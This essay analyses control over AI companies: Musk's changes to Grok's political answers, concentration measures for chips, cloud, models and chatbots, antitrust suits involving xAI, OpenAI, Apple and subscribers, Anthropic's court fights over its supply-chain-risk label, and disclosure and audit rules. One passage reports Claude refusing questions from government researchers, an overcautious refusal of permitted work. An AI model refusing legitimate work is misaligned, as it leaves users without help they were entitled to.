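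Musk intervened openly on another occasion. The New York Times reported in September 2025 that Grok had told a user in July that misinformation was the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk apologised for the answer and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day Grok named low birth rates as the biggest threat, a subject Musk often posts about. The newspaper also put a set of political questions to versions of Grok with different instructions, and found that the changes up to 11 July had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions. This is the clearest of the 2025 cases, because Musk announced the change himself and outsiders could observe the result.

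A chief executive is entitled to decide how his company's product behaves, and people at other companies also choose what their chatbots will say about politics. But Altman's directors could dismiss him for abusing that power, and Dario Amodei has both directors and trustees. Since the SpaceX listing, the only shareholders who could dismiss Musk are those who hold Class B shares.

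## Market evidence and the competition lawsuits

People who dislike how Musk runs Grok have no vote at SpaceX, but they can switch to another chatbot. The risk of losing customers limits what any owner can do with a product, as long as those customers have alternatives. Most parts of the AI industry are concentrated by the usual measures, though the leading companies have often changed places. Musk's companies are suing OpenAI under competition law in California and Texas, and a group of subscribers is suing four AI companies, including his.

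### How to measure concentration

Measuring concentration starts with defining the relevant market, meaning the products customers treat as reasonable substitutes and the area in which they can buy them. American enforcers often test a proposed market by imagining that one company sold everything in it. The market is wide enough if that company could profitably raise its prices by about 5 percent. If too many customers would switch to another product for the increase to be profitable, that product belongs in the market too. This test is hard to apply to chatbots because most people use them for free, so economists may have to imagine a drop in quality instead, such as more advertising.

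Market power is the ability to keep prices above the competitive level, or quality below it, without losing so many customers that doing so becomes unprofitable. A large market share suggests market power but does not prove it, since a company with 70 percent of sales may still have to offer competitive prices and quality if its customers can leave easily.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index combines the shares of all the companies in a market by squaring each percentage and adding up the results. Suppose four companies have shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent. The index is then

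40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000.

A monopoly scores 10,000. Squaring market shares gives large companies extra weight, so the biggest of these four, with 40 percent of sales, contributes more than half of the index. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score, which here is 3.3.

Under the merger guidelines that the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued in 2023, a market is highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800 on the index. A market of five equal companies would score just above that threshold and a market of six just below it. The example market, at 3,000, is far above it. The agencies use the index mainly to judge mergers. When companies with shares a and b merge, the index rises by (a + b)² − a² − b², or 2ab. A merger of the two smallest companies in the example would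 add 400 points, and the agencies presume that a merger is harmful if it adds more than 100 in a highly concentrated market. No American law forbids a market score of 3,000 if the companies reached it by selling better products.

### Chips, cloud computing, models and chatbots

An AI company needs chips, data centres to run them in, a trained model, and a product that people use. A different organisation tracks each of these. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates how much of the world's AI computing power comes from each designer's chips. Synergy Research Group tracks spending on cloud computing, the renting of computers in someone else's data centre. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, estimates what businesses spend on AI models, and Similarweb counts visits to chatbots' websites. The index scores in the table are calculated from the shares these organisations publish.

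| Part of the industry | Measure and date | Largest shares | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Computing power in use, start of 2026 | Nvidia, over 60% | Over 3,600 |
| Cloud computing | Spending, third quarter of 2025 | Amazon 29%, Microsoft 20%, Google 13% | About 1,400 to 1,600 |
| Models | Business spending, 2025 | Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% | About 2,800 to 2,900 |
| Chatbots | Website visits, January 2026 | ChatGPT 64.5%, Gemini 21.5% | About 4,650 |

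Only cloud computing is below 1,800, and that figure probably understates concentration in the part of the market that matters for frontier AI. It covers cloud services of all kinds, including ordinary storage and web hosting, whereas a company training a frontier model needs tens of thousands of linked AI chips, which fewer providers can supply. The chip figure also depends on how the market is defined. Epoch AI counts the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres. A developer that wants to buy chips outright has fewer choices, and Nvidia's share of that narrower market would be higher.

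The figures for models come from Menlo Ventures, which owns part of Anthropic and so has an interest in the results. Menlo also counts Google and Anthropic as separate competitors, although Google owns a large stake in Anthropic. Counting them as one company would add 2 × 40 × 21, or 1,680 points, to the index. That would overstate their connection, because Google has no votes in Anthropic, but the ordinary index leaves out such ties entirely.

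Shares can also change quickly. A year before the January 2026 count, ChatGPT had about 87 percent of visits, which alone would put the index above 7,500. The market has become much less concentrated since then, but the index is still more than twice the threshold. Counts of website visits leave out phone apps and the assistants built into office software, so they are only a rough guide to how many people use each chatbot.

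### Changes at the top and the cost of staying there

The best evidence against a permanent AI monopoly is how often the lead changes. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines models' results on many tests into a single score. In a 2026 data insight on how long GPT-4 had led the index, Epoch counted 17 changes of lead from February 2024 through June 2026, about one every seven weeks. A company overtaken that often has little time to exploit customers who will switch for a better model.

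Companies outside the leading group are also close behind. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compares the best closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. A customer willing to wait about four months can therefore get similar performance without depending on a closed developer. This alternative limits the prices of older models more than those of the newest ones. It also depends on open developers continuing to publish their models, which nobody can make them do.

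Even 17 changes of lead can all happen among a handful of companies, though, and the cost of joining them keeps rising. Cottier and colleagues (2024) estimated in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the cost of the largest training runs had multiplied by 2.4 each year since 2016. At that rate, costs rise about fourteenfold in three years. In 2017, Sutskever guessed that the hardware for AGI would cost under $10 billion in total. Anthropic alone now has payments of about seven times that amount due within a year, nearly all for computing.

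*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) describes how such spending can reinforce itself. Access to computing produces better models, which attract customers, whose money pays for more computing. The article also points out that several competing models may all depend on the same chip supplier or cloud provider. It reviews other people's research and does not measure concentration, but the figures for chips fit its argument. Customers can choose among several good chatbots, but most of the companies behind them compete for Nvidia's chips.

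The richest suppliers are also investors in the companies they supply. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-OpenAI Trial Previews How Antitrust Will Steer AI’s Future* (2026), an opinion piece by the Berkeley law professor Prasad Krishnamurthy, calls it the paradox of AI competition that OpenAI and Anthropic look like challengers to the big technology companies but depend on them for money and computing. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon has committed up to $8 billion to Anthropic. Krishnamurthy also lists three deals in which a large company took over a smaller rival's staff or technology without buying the company: Microsoft's with Inflection, Amazon's with Adept and Google's with Character.AI. As of May 2026, the FTC had investigated such arrangements but not challenged any in court. Krishnamurthy doubts that banning them would help much, because Microsoft, for example, might spend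 the money on its own models instead.

The evidence is mixed. No company has secured a lasting lead in AI models so far, but very few can afford to compete for one, and they buy from an even smaller group of suppliers.

### Musk's competition claims in California

Musk added competition claims to his lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft in November 2024, when he also added xAI as a plaintiff. Krishnamurthy incorrectly wrote that the complaint never mentioned antitrust, the American term for competition law. The only detailed ruling on these claims so far came in March 2025, when Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused Musk's request for a preliminary injunction.

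The main claim was that OpenAI and Microsoft had told OpenAI's investors not to fund its competitors. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal without examining their effects. They judge the rest under the "rule of reason", which requires evidence about the market, the companies' power in it and the agreement's actual effect on competition. xAI argued mainly for the stricter treatment, calling the instruction a group boycott, in which competitors join to cut a rival off from something it needs.

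A group boycott requires an agreement between companies at the same level of the market, and the judge saw no evidence of one. According to the order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, xAI relied on three newspaper articles and could not produce a statement from any investor. Altman swore that OpenAI had not made boycotting competitors a condition of investing. He said it had told certain investors with access to confidential information that they would lose that access if they took an active stake in a competitor. The judge thought there could be good business reasons for such a rule. She also noted that xAI had raised more than $11 billion, some of it from OpenAI's own investors, which made it hard to argue that the rule had deprived xAI of funding.

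xAI made a broader argument too. It said that generative AI strongly favours whoever gets ahead first, so that a court could not repair the damage later. This is close to what Stuart Russell later told the jury about the first company to reach AGI. xAI's only evidence was a remark by Microsoft's chief executive that OpenAI had enjoyed a two-year lead, and the judge said one remark could not support so large a claim. The frequent changes of lead since 2024 also count against it, at least for today's models.

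The other competition claim concerned people who sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI. The Clayton Act bars the same person from serving as a director or officer of two competing companies above a certain size. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, sat on Microsoft's board and, until March 2023, on OpenAI's. Deannah Templeton, a Microsoft employee, was a non-voting observer at OpenAI until July 2024. The judge dismissed the claim because both had left OpenAI before Musk's side brought it and there was no good evidence that either would return.

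The judge postponed the remaining competition claims indefinitely in April 2025 (Atkins, 2025, *OpenAI And Musk Get 2026 Trial Date, Likely Sans Microsoft*). The jurors in 2026 therefore had no competition claim to decide, though they heard a great deal about the race between AI companies. After their verdict, the judge said that one lesson of the trial was that "there is a lot of competition in this particular industry" (Swift, 2026, *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims*).

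On 10 June she put her doubts in writing, in an order that cited "fierce competition" in AI as a reason to question whether the remaining claims could succeed, Mondaq reported. She did not dismiss them, because the two sides had not yet argued the point properly. Musk and xAI decided not to rewrite their complaint, so they will have to rely on the facts already in it. Their case now covers the alleged restriction on investors, OpenAI's exclusive licence of its technology to Microsoft, and the deal that made Microsoft OpenAI's exclusive supplier of computing, along with related claims about pricing, advertising and unfair competition.

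The licence and the computing deal raise the question of exclusive dealing, in which one company agrees not to buy from, or sell to, another's competitors. Such deals are common and usually legal. They become illegal when they foreclose, or close off to rivals, a substantial part of the market. When the US government sued Microsoft over its treatment of rival web browsers, the appeals court said in 2001 that plaintiffs usually have to show foreclosure of roughly 40 or 50 percent of the market.

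The judge's point about fierce competition is a good reason to doubt that the deals closed off so much of the market. But competition can be fierce and still be weaker than it would have been without an illegal agreement. Still, xAI would have to show which customers, chips or investors it lost, and that the loss hurt competition generally rather than just xAI. xAI is a poor example of a rival shut out of the market because it has raised so much money and built a leading model.

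Customers have had little more success with a similar theory. ChatGPT users sued Microsoft, alleging that it undermined OpenAI by forcing it to use only Microsoft's cloud. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reported that a federal judge in California dismissed their antitrust claim but refused to send the case to private arbitration. The ruling does not settle xAI's claims, because competitors and customers have to show different kinds of harm. *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* (Swift and Wilts, 2026) reported in July that Musk appeared to be the only private litigant broadly challenging the alliances between AI developers and big technology companies.

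### OpenAI's counterclaims and the mediation

OpenAI countersued in April 2025, accusing Musk of unfair business practices under California law and of interfering with its business prospects. Part of the dispute concerns his 2025 offer for OpenAI's assets, which its board rejected. The Hill's *Judge rejects Musk’s bid to dismiss OpenAI harassment claims* reported that OpenAI described a "years-long harassment campaign" and that the judge found the allegations sufficient to go forward. She has not ruled on whether they are true. Musk and xAI denied the allegations in a formal answer on 10 August 2026.

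OpenAI accuses Musk of using a takeover bid and the courts to slow a competitor down, and Musk accuses OpenAI of using its investors and its alliance with Microsoft to do the same to him. Both accusations could be true, but neither would show that the accuser is better suited to control AI.

On 1 July 2026 the judge appointed a mediator, R. David Proctor, to try to settle all remaining disputes between the parties. MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute* (2026) calls him a senior federal judge in Alabama, while NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator* calls him retired and in private practice. Each side must send people with full authority to settle. The talks are confidential, and Proctor will tell the court only whether they took place and succeeded. If they fail, he is to stay on as a special master (an assistant to the judge) and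 help identify the main competition arguments and the legal questions that could decide them.

A settlement would end the dispute between the companies but could keep the most useful evidence private. Much of what the founders wrote about control in 2017 became public well before the trial, through court filings and OpenAI's published replies. If the competition claims go forward, they might similarly reveal what OpenAI and Microsoft promised each other and what they asked of investors.

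### The Texas suit over ChatGPT on the iPhone

X Corp, which runs the social network X, and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in federal court in Fort Worth, Texas, on 25 August 2025. They object to the deal that built ChatGPT into the iPhone. According to iClarified's *Judge Allows Elon Musk's Antitrust Lawsuit Against Apple and OpenAI to Proceed*, the two companies say the deal made ChatGPT the only AI chatbot connected to core iPhone features such as the voice assistant Siri. They argue that rivals like Grok would lose access to billions of users' questions, which they need to grow and improve. They also accused Apple of ranking rival chatbots and X lower in its App Store, and asked for billions of dollars in damages.

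Apple and OpenAI replied that the deal was not exclusive and that Apple could add other models. In November 2025, Judge Mark Pittman refused to dismiss the suit, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Apple Lose Bid to Toss Musk xAI Suit Over Competition* (2025). He gave no reasons, so the ruling is little help in judging how strong the suit is.

Apple settled, and the court dismissed the claims against it on 14 September 2026. The terms are secret, even from OpenAI, the remaining defendant. Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms* reported that the court considered them irrelevant to the claims against OpenAI. OpenAI has asked for judgment without a trial, again arguing that its deal with Apple is not exclusive. According to Koenig (2026) in Law360, X and xAI responded in October that a jury should decide whether the deal is exclusive and how much of the market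 it closed off. Infobae, an Argentine news site, reported that Pittman has set a jury trial of three or four days for 15 March 2027, if the case is still going.

How much of the market an exclusive deal closes off depends on how that market is defined. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all chatbot questions asked on phones come from iPhones, and a tenth of those pass through Siri. Even a fully exclusive deal would then close off only 5 percent of the phone market, because iPhone owners can still download Grok. If the market is chatbots built into the iPhone's own software, the same deal would close off all of it. X and xAI need a definition closer to the narrow one, and must explain why an app is not a reasonable substitute for a built-in chatbot.

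Apple and Google announced in January 2026 that Google's Gemini models would support a new version of Siri. This makes it harder to argue that Apple's deal with OpenAI locked every rival out of the iPhone, though it does not prove what the contract allowed in 2024 or 2025.

### The subscribers' suit over slowing down

Competition law can also hinder companies that try to agree on safety. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly supported him the same day. Six days later four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the current name of Musk's AI business. Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the subscribers object to competitors agreeing to slow down, because slower progress makes paid subscriptions worth less,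 but don't mind if a company slows down on its own.

Agreements among competitors to offer less than they otherwise would are among the clearest violations of competition law, and good motives may not make them legal. In 1978 a professional society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the US Supreme Court by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to accept an argument that competition itself was dangerous. The AI companies could distinguish their case by showing that they had agreed on safety tests rather than on speed.

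The subscribers still have to prove an agreement. Four executives' endorsements of the same essay are weaker evidence than a signed plan or a private promise. The subscribers also cite a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several AI companies described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. That pressure gives the companies a motive to agree, but it also supports their argument that none of them could easily slow down alone.

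Amodei anticipated the legal problem. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported that he had asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", while Altman said the companies need not wait for one. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported that a judge refused in November to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case. It therefore remains a defendant alongside OpenAI, which it is suing in two other courts.

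The subscribers' lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI could kill everyone if private agreements between powerful companies controlled its safety. This objection is about who makes the decisions, and it does not fit well with the claim he filed. If he wins, each company will decide separately how fast to go, and the public will still have no say.

### The limits of competition law

At a hearing in February 2025, Gonzalez Rogers called Musk's case "billionaires vs. billionaires", Fortune reported. Competition law allows billionaires to sue each other, but any private plaintiff has to show an injury of the kind the law is meant to prevent, such as higher prices, worse products or exclusion from a market. Someone who pays a fair price for a good chatbot has no such injury, even if she fears what its owner will do next.

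If five AI companies each had 20 percent of the market and were completely controlled by their founders, the index would be 2,000, slightly above the threshold. It would still be 2,000 if the founders gave up control and the public elected all five boards, because the index measures how sales are divided, not who can remove the people in charge. As long as the companies competed honestly, a court would have no reason to interfere in either case.

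Competition still protects people. A user who objected to Grok's answers in 2025 could switch to ChatGPT, and the fear of losing users gave xAI a reason to fix them. But switching helps only with harms that a customer can notice and avoid. If a company releases a model that helps someone attack a power grid, the victims may include people who have never used it. In his broader account of private power, Marciniak worries most about services that are important, hard to replace and run in secret, and that give the people they affect no effective way to have a decision reviewed. Competition makes a service easier to replace without giving those people a right of review.

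The available remedies are narrow too. If xAI won in California, the court could award it money and bar OpenAI and Microsoft from restricting investors or suppliers. Musk would benefit and would still control xAI. Even if a court broke up a large company, the judge would choose new owners for its parts based on their ability to compete.

Krishnamurthy concludes that antitrust alone cannot make AI companies independent of the large technology firms, and that anyone who wants them to be independent has to say who will fund them. He suggests combining several sources, including the stock market and public money. Anthropic's listing raised about $81 billion from the public, which should make it less dependent on Amazon and Google, but the people who bought shares received almost no say in how the company is run.

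## Government power over AI companies and the companies' rights

Competition law leaves the owners of AI companies in charge, but governments have other ways to take decisions away from them. A government can stop buying from a company, make it disclose information, inspect it, or keep its products off the market. In 2026, American courts considered challenges to two such uses of power. Anthropic sued the US defence department over its reaction to the limits Anthropic had set on military use of Claude, and xAI challenged a California law that makes developers describe their training data.

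### Anthropic's limits on military use

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the terms. Anthropic let the defence department use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human deciding. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the department typed into Claude and could not switch the model off.

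In the autumn of 2025 the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote existing law. The first argument is a technical judgment that a manufacturer is well placed to make. The second is partly a view of what the law should be, which an elected government has a better claim to decide.

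On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, the department would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct companies to fill defence orders, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

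Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Donald Trump posted an order on social media telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain label and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and wrote that the president and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives".

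Hegseth was right that a private company should not be able to halt a military operation, and Amodei had said much the same. But Anthropic did not have a veto in the ordinary sense, since its refusal could not stop the department from doing anything with another supplier's model. Hegseth had told Amodei that he had many other suppliers. The closest thing to a veto was an arrangement that Emil Michael, the department's negotiator, said Anthropic had proposed in December 2025. Officers who wanted an exception to one of the limits would have had to call the company in real time. That could have been a serious problem in an emergency if they had come to depend on Claude.

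### The California ruling

The department issued its formal decisions in early March under two laws. One, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, deals with the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* (2026) called the law's use against an American company apparently unprecedented. The other, section 4713 of title 41, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and covers tampering by "any person". Anthropic had to challenge the two decisions separately, so on 9 March it filed one case in a federal trial court in San Francisco and another in the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia (the D.C. Circuit).

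In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026) quoted her as writing that if the military was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude". On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

The first was about speech. The First Amendment forbids the government from punishing people for criticising it. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for that response. The government could still win by proving that it would have acted the same way without the speech. It argued that Anthropic had merely refused a contract term, but Lin was not persuaded, because Michael's memo justifying the label listed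 Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had risen.

Courts give the government more freedom when it acts as an employer or customer, and weigh its interest in getting work done against the employee's or supplier's right to speak. Lin thought this approach did not apply, since a customer cannot forbid other companies to deal with a supplier. She added that the government would lose even if it did apply, because neither Trump's order nor Hegseth's was a reasonable way to prevent sabotage. Trump's covered agencies with no part in national security, and Hegseth's covered business unrelated to the military.

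Anthropic's second constitutional claim was about due process. Before the government takes away someone's liberty or property, it usually has to give them notice and a chance to respond. Lin found that Anthropic had a liberty interest in its reputation together with its right to compete for government work. She did not decide whether it also had a property right in its existing contracts. She then weighed this liberty interest against the government's reasons for skipping a hearing, and considered how likely a mistake was without one.

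A mistake was likely because Michael's main fear was wrong. He wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, but Anthropic gave evidence that it had no access to Claude once the military had installed it, and the government did not dispute this. The government argued instead that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a later version. But the department tests each new model and decides when to install it, so Lin saw no emergency that could justify acting before hearing from Anthropic.

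Lin also found that the label did not fit section 3252, which is aimed at covert sabotage rather than open disagreement about a contract. Michael had written the risk assessment while negotiating with the company, even though the department's rules gave that job to its intelligence under secretary. He finished it one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. On 4 March, the day after the formal decision, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, which makes it hard to believe that he considered the company a saboteur.

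Anthropic also argued that Trump had no authority to issue his order. The leading precedent is from 1952, when the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. Lin rejected Anthropic's argument because the company had mentioned the relevant laws only in passing and had not shown that Trump clearly exceeded his powers. Her ruling protects Anthropic from punishment but leaves the department free to choose another supplier.

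### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit in Washington, however, refused on 8 April to suspend the other label while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of courts managing how the military obtained AI during a war. At a hearing in May, described in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", while Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought Hegseth had spectacularly overreached.

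On 25 September the court upheld the label by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority did not reject Lin's reading of section 3252 but held that the 2018 law is broader and does not require a hostile motive. That law covers anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" a product, and the majority took manipulation to include the way Anthropic trains Claude, even if the company can't touch the model afterwards.

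The majority also deferred more to the department, requiring only that its decision be reasonable. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two incidents that the majority relied on. Claude refused to answer questions from researchers at a government agency, and Anthropic had suggested that a military operation would violate its terms. Lin considered what appear to be the same incidents and gave them little weight. The agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. In the second incident, an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor a question, and Amodei told the department before it acted that the company had no objection.

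Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 law also required malicious intent. The Clearinghouse's summary almost certainly misstates her view as the opposite, that Anthropic did fit the law's definition.

The rulings conflict less than their results suggest, since they concern different laws. The courts disagree mainly about why the government acted. The D.C. Circuit concluded that the government was responding to Anthropic's refusal of the contract term, not to its public advocacy. The order of events gives this some support, because Hegseth threatened the label two days before Amodei's public refusal and told him he could avoid it by agreeing. But the press had been covering the dispute for weeks by then, and the refusal does not explain why Hegseth tried to stop other companies from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. The refusal probably started the dispute, and the public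 criticism probably made the government's response harsher.

The majority's treatment of due process is less convincing. The department had not given Anthropic the notice and chance to respond that the 2018 law normally requires. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the judges called this harmless because a hearing "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. That reasoning gives companies the least protection against officials who have already made up their minds.

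On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could apply to every government contractor. That is a litigant's description, but the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* likewise argued that the government could now use the law against American suppliers whose restrictions hinder it. On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would grant one because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

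For now, the department can exclude Claude from its contracts under the 2018 law, but Lin's injunction blocks the other label, Hegseth's boycott and most agencies' use of Trump's order. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) observed that the government "only had to win once" to create risks for companies that use Claude in federal work. The government can use a second law against a supplier after losing under the first.

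Neither court had to decide whether the government could make Anthropic supply Claude without its limits. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so this dispute has not tested the most direct way to take control from a developer. Anthropic could afford to refuse. It told Lin the measures might cost it billions of dollars in 2026, yet it still sold shares to the public in November. A smaller supplier that depended on military contracts might have given in.

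### xAI and California's training-data law

California's law AB 2013 took effect in January 2026. It requires companies that offer generative AI to the public to post a summary of the data they used to train it. The summary must cover matters such as where the data came from, whether it includes copyrighted or personal information, and how the company cleaned it. xAI sued shortly before the law took effect.

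xAI's main argument was about property. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without paying for it, and the Supreme Court decided in 1984 that trade secrets can count as property. xAI said its choice of data was a trade secret that would lose its value if competitors could read about it. It also argued that the law forced it to speak, and that the law was too vague to satisfy due process because it did not make clear how detailed a summary had to be.

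A federal judge refused to block the law in March 2026. He thought xAI had described its secrets too generally and had not shown that its data or methods differed from its competitors'. He was also not persuaded by the speech claim, because the law requires facts about a product, not the company's opinions. Courts usually allow a government to require factual statements from businesses if it has a good enough reason. xAI appealed, and Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reported that California defended the law as serving "an important governmental interest" in transparency.

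Both sides' arguments depend partly on how much detail the law requires. If a few general sentences are enough, xAI will lose very little, but the public will also learn very little. If the law requires enough detail for a buyer to judge the model, that detail may also be useful to a competitor, which would strengthen xAI's property claim. The court did not finally settle that question when it refused a preliminary injunction.

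xAI's position is weaker than Anthropic's was in San Francisco because the California law applies to its competitors as well. Nobody had to guess whether officials were punishing xAI for something it had said. General rules of this kind are easier to defend under the Constitution than orders against one company, and they also leave less room for a politician to reward friends and punish critics.

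### What outsiders can require before or after a release

The European Union has the strongest powers over the models themselves. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data, so xAI would face a similar duty in Europe even if it won in California. Developers of the most capable models must also test them for serious risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

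Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and test a model itself or through independent experts. It can also tell a developer to restrict a model, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers began in August 2026. But the Act does not require developers to get permission before releasing a general-purpose model, and the Commission cannot keep one off the American market.

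Illinois's SB 315 requires audits of frontier AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. An auditor can find out whether a company follows its own safety procedures, which a public summary cannot show. Bad findings can embarrass a company or give a regulator evidence, but an audit does not by itself stop a release.

The White House has relied on promises from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, signed a voluntary accord that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce it in court. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) described it as a way for the companies to police themselves. Anthropic signed it four days after the D.C. Circuit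 upheld the government's decision to treat the company as a risk.

Amodei had made a more demanding commitment in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his September essay calling for a slowdown. He committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company and can examine its systems during development. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could learn of a problem much earlier than a regulator who waits for documents. But a company can host evaluators without agreeing to obey them, and it can end a voluntary arrangement whenever it wants.

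| Measure | What outsiders get | Can they stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documents, tests and corrective measures, backed by fines | Yes, but only in the EU |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits | Not by an audit alone |
| California's AB 2013 | A public summary of training data | Not directly |
| US supply chain laws | Power to exclude a supplier from defence contracts | No, only use under those contracts |
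| White House accord | Promised internal controls and outside auditors | No |
| Embedded evaluators | Early access to a company's systems | Only if the company agrees |

Someone outside the company can stop a release in Europe, at least on paper, but none of the American measures in the table gives anyone a general power to do so. The power state attorneys general have over OpenAI does not extend to xAI or Meta.

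### Control by a president

Trump has argued that AI needs no such rules, as Axios (2026) reported in September in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*. Relying on the president would put a great deal of control over AI in one person's hands, which is what people fear about Musk and Altman. The usual reply is that a president is different because he answers to voters, courts and Congress. The Anthropic dispute shows how well those checks work in practice.

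The courts acted, but agencies moved faster. On the Friday that Trump posted his order, two agencies announced that they were cutting off access to Claude. The department did not write down its reasons until the following week. Lin suspended the measures 27 days after the post, and the government then had to defend them with documents and sworn statements. In this respect a president is more accountable than a company's controlling owner, since nobody could demand the same of Musk when xAI changed Grok's political answers in 2025.

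Lin's evidence came largely from the officials themselves, though. Trump and Hegseth attacked Anthropic's politics in public, and Michael put its press statements in his memo. A more discreet president could have told the department to let its contracts with Anthropic lapse and say nothing, which would have left a court with much less evidence. When Lin asked the government's lawyer whether the government could cancel a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, the lawyer would not say that this was illegal.

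The D.C. Circuit's deference weakens the check further. Two of the three judges on the case were Trump appointees, and both sided with the government, but three votes are too few to show that the appointments affected the outcome. The majority's reasoning matters more because any president could rely on it. If judges ask only whether a national security decision was reasonable, and don't require a hearing that would not have changed the official's mind, the president's officials will win most close cases.

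Congress did less than the courts. Section 3252 requires the defence secretary to tell congressional committees which milder measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent six identical letters that didn't discuss any, and Congress did not ask him for more information before Lin ruled. Congress could still change the law or refuse to fund particular projects, but legislators in the president's party are often reluctant to confront him.

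Voters decide who is president, but they choose him for many reasons besides AI and have to wait up to four years to replace him. Trump cannot run again, so only his party will face them. Voters also could not easily object to government actions they did not know about, such as secret surveillance of themselves, which is one of the uses Anthropic refused to allow.

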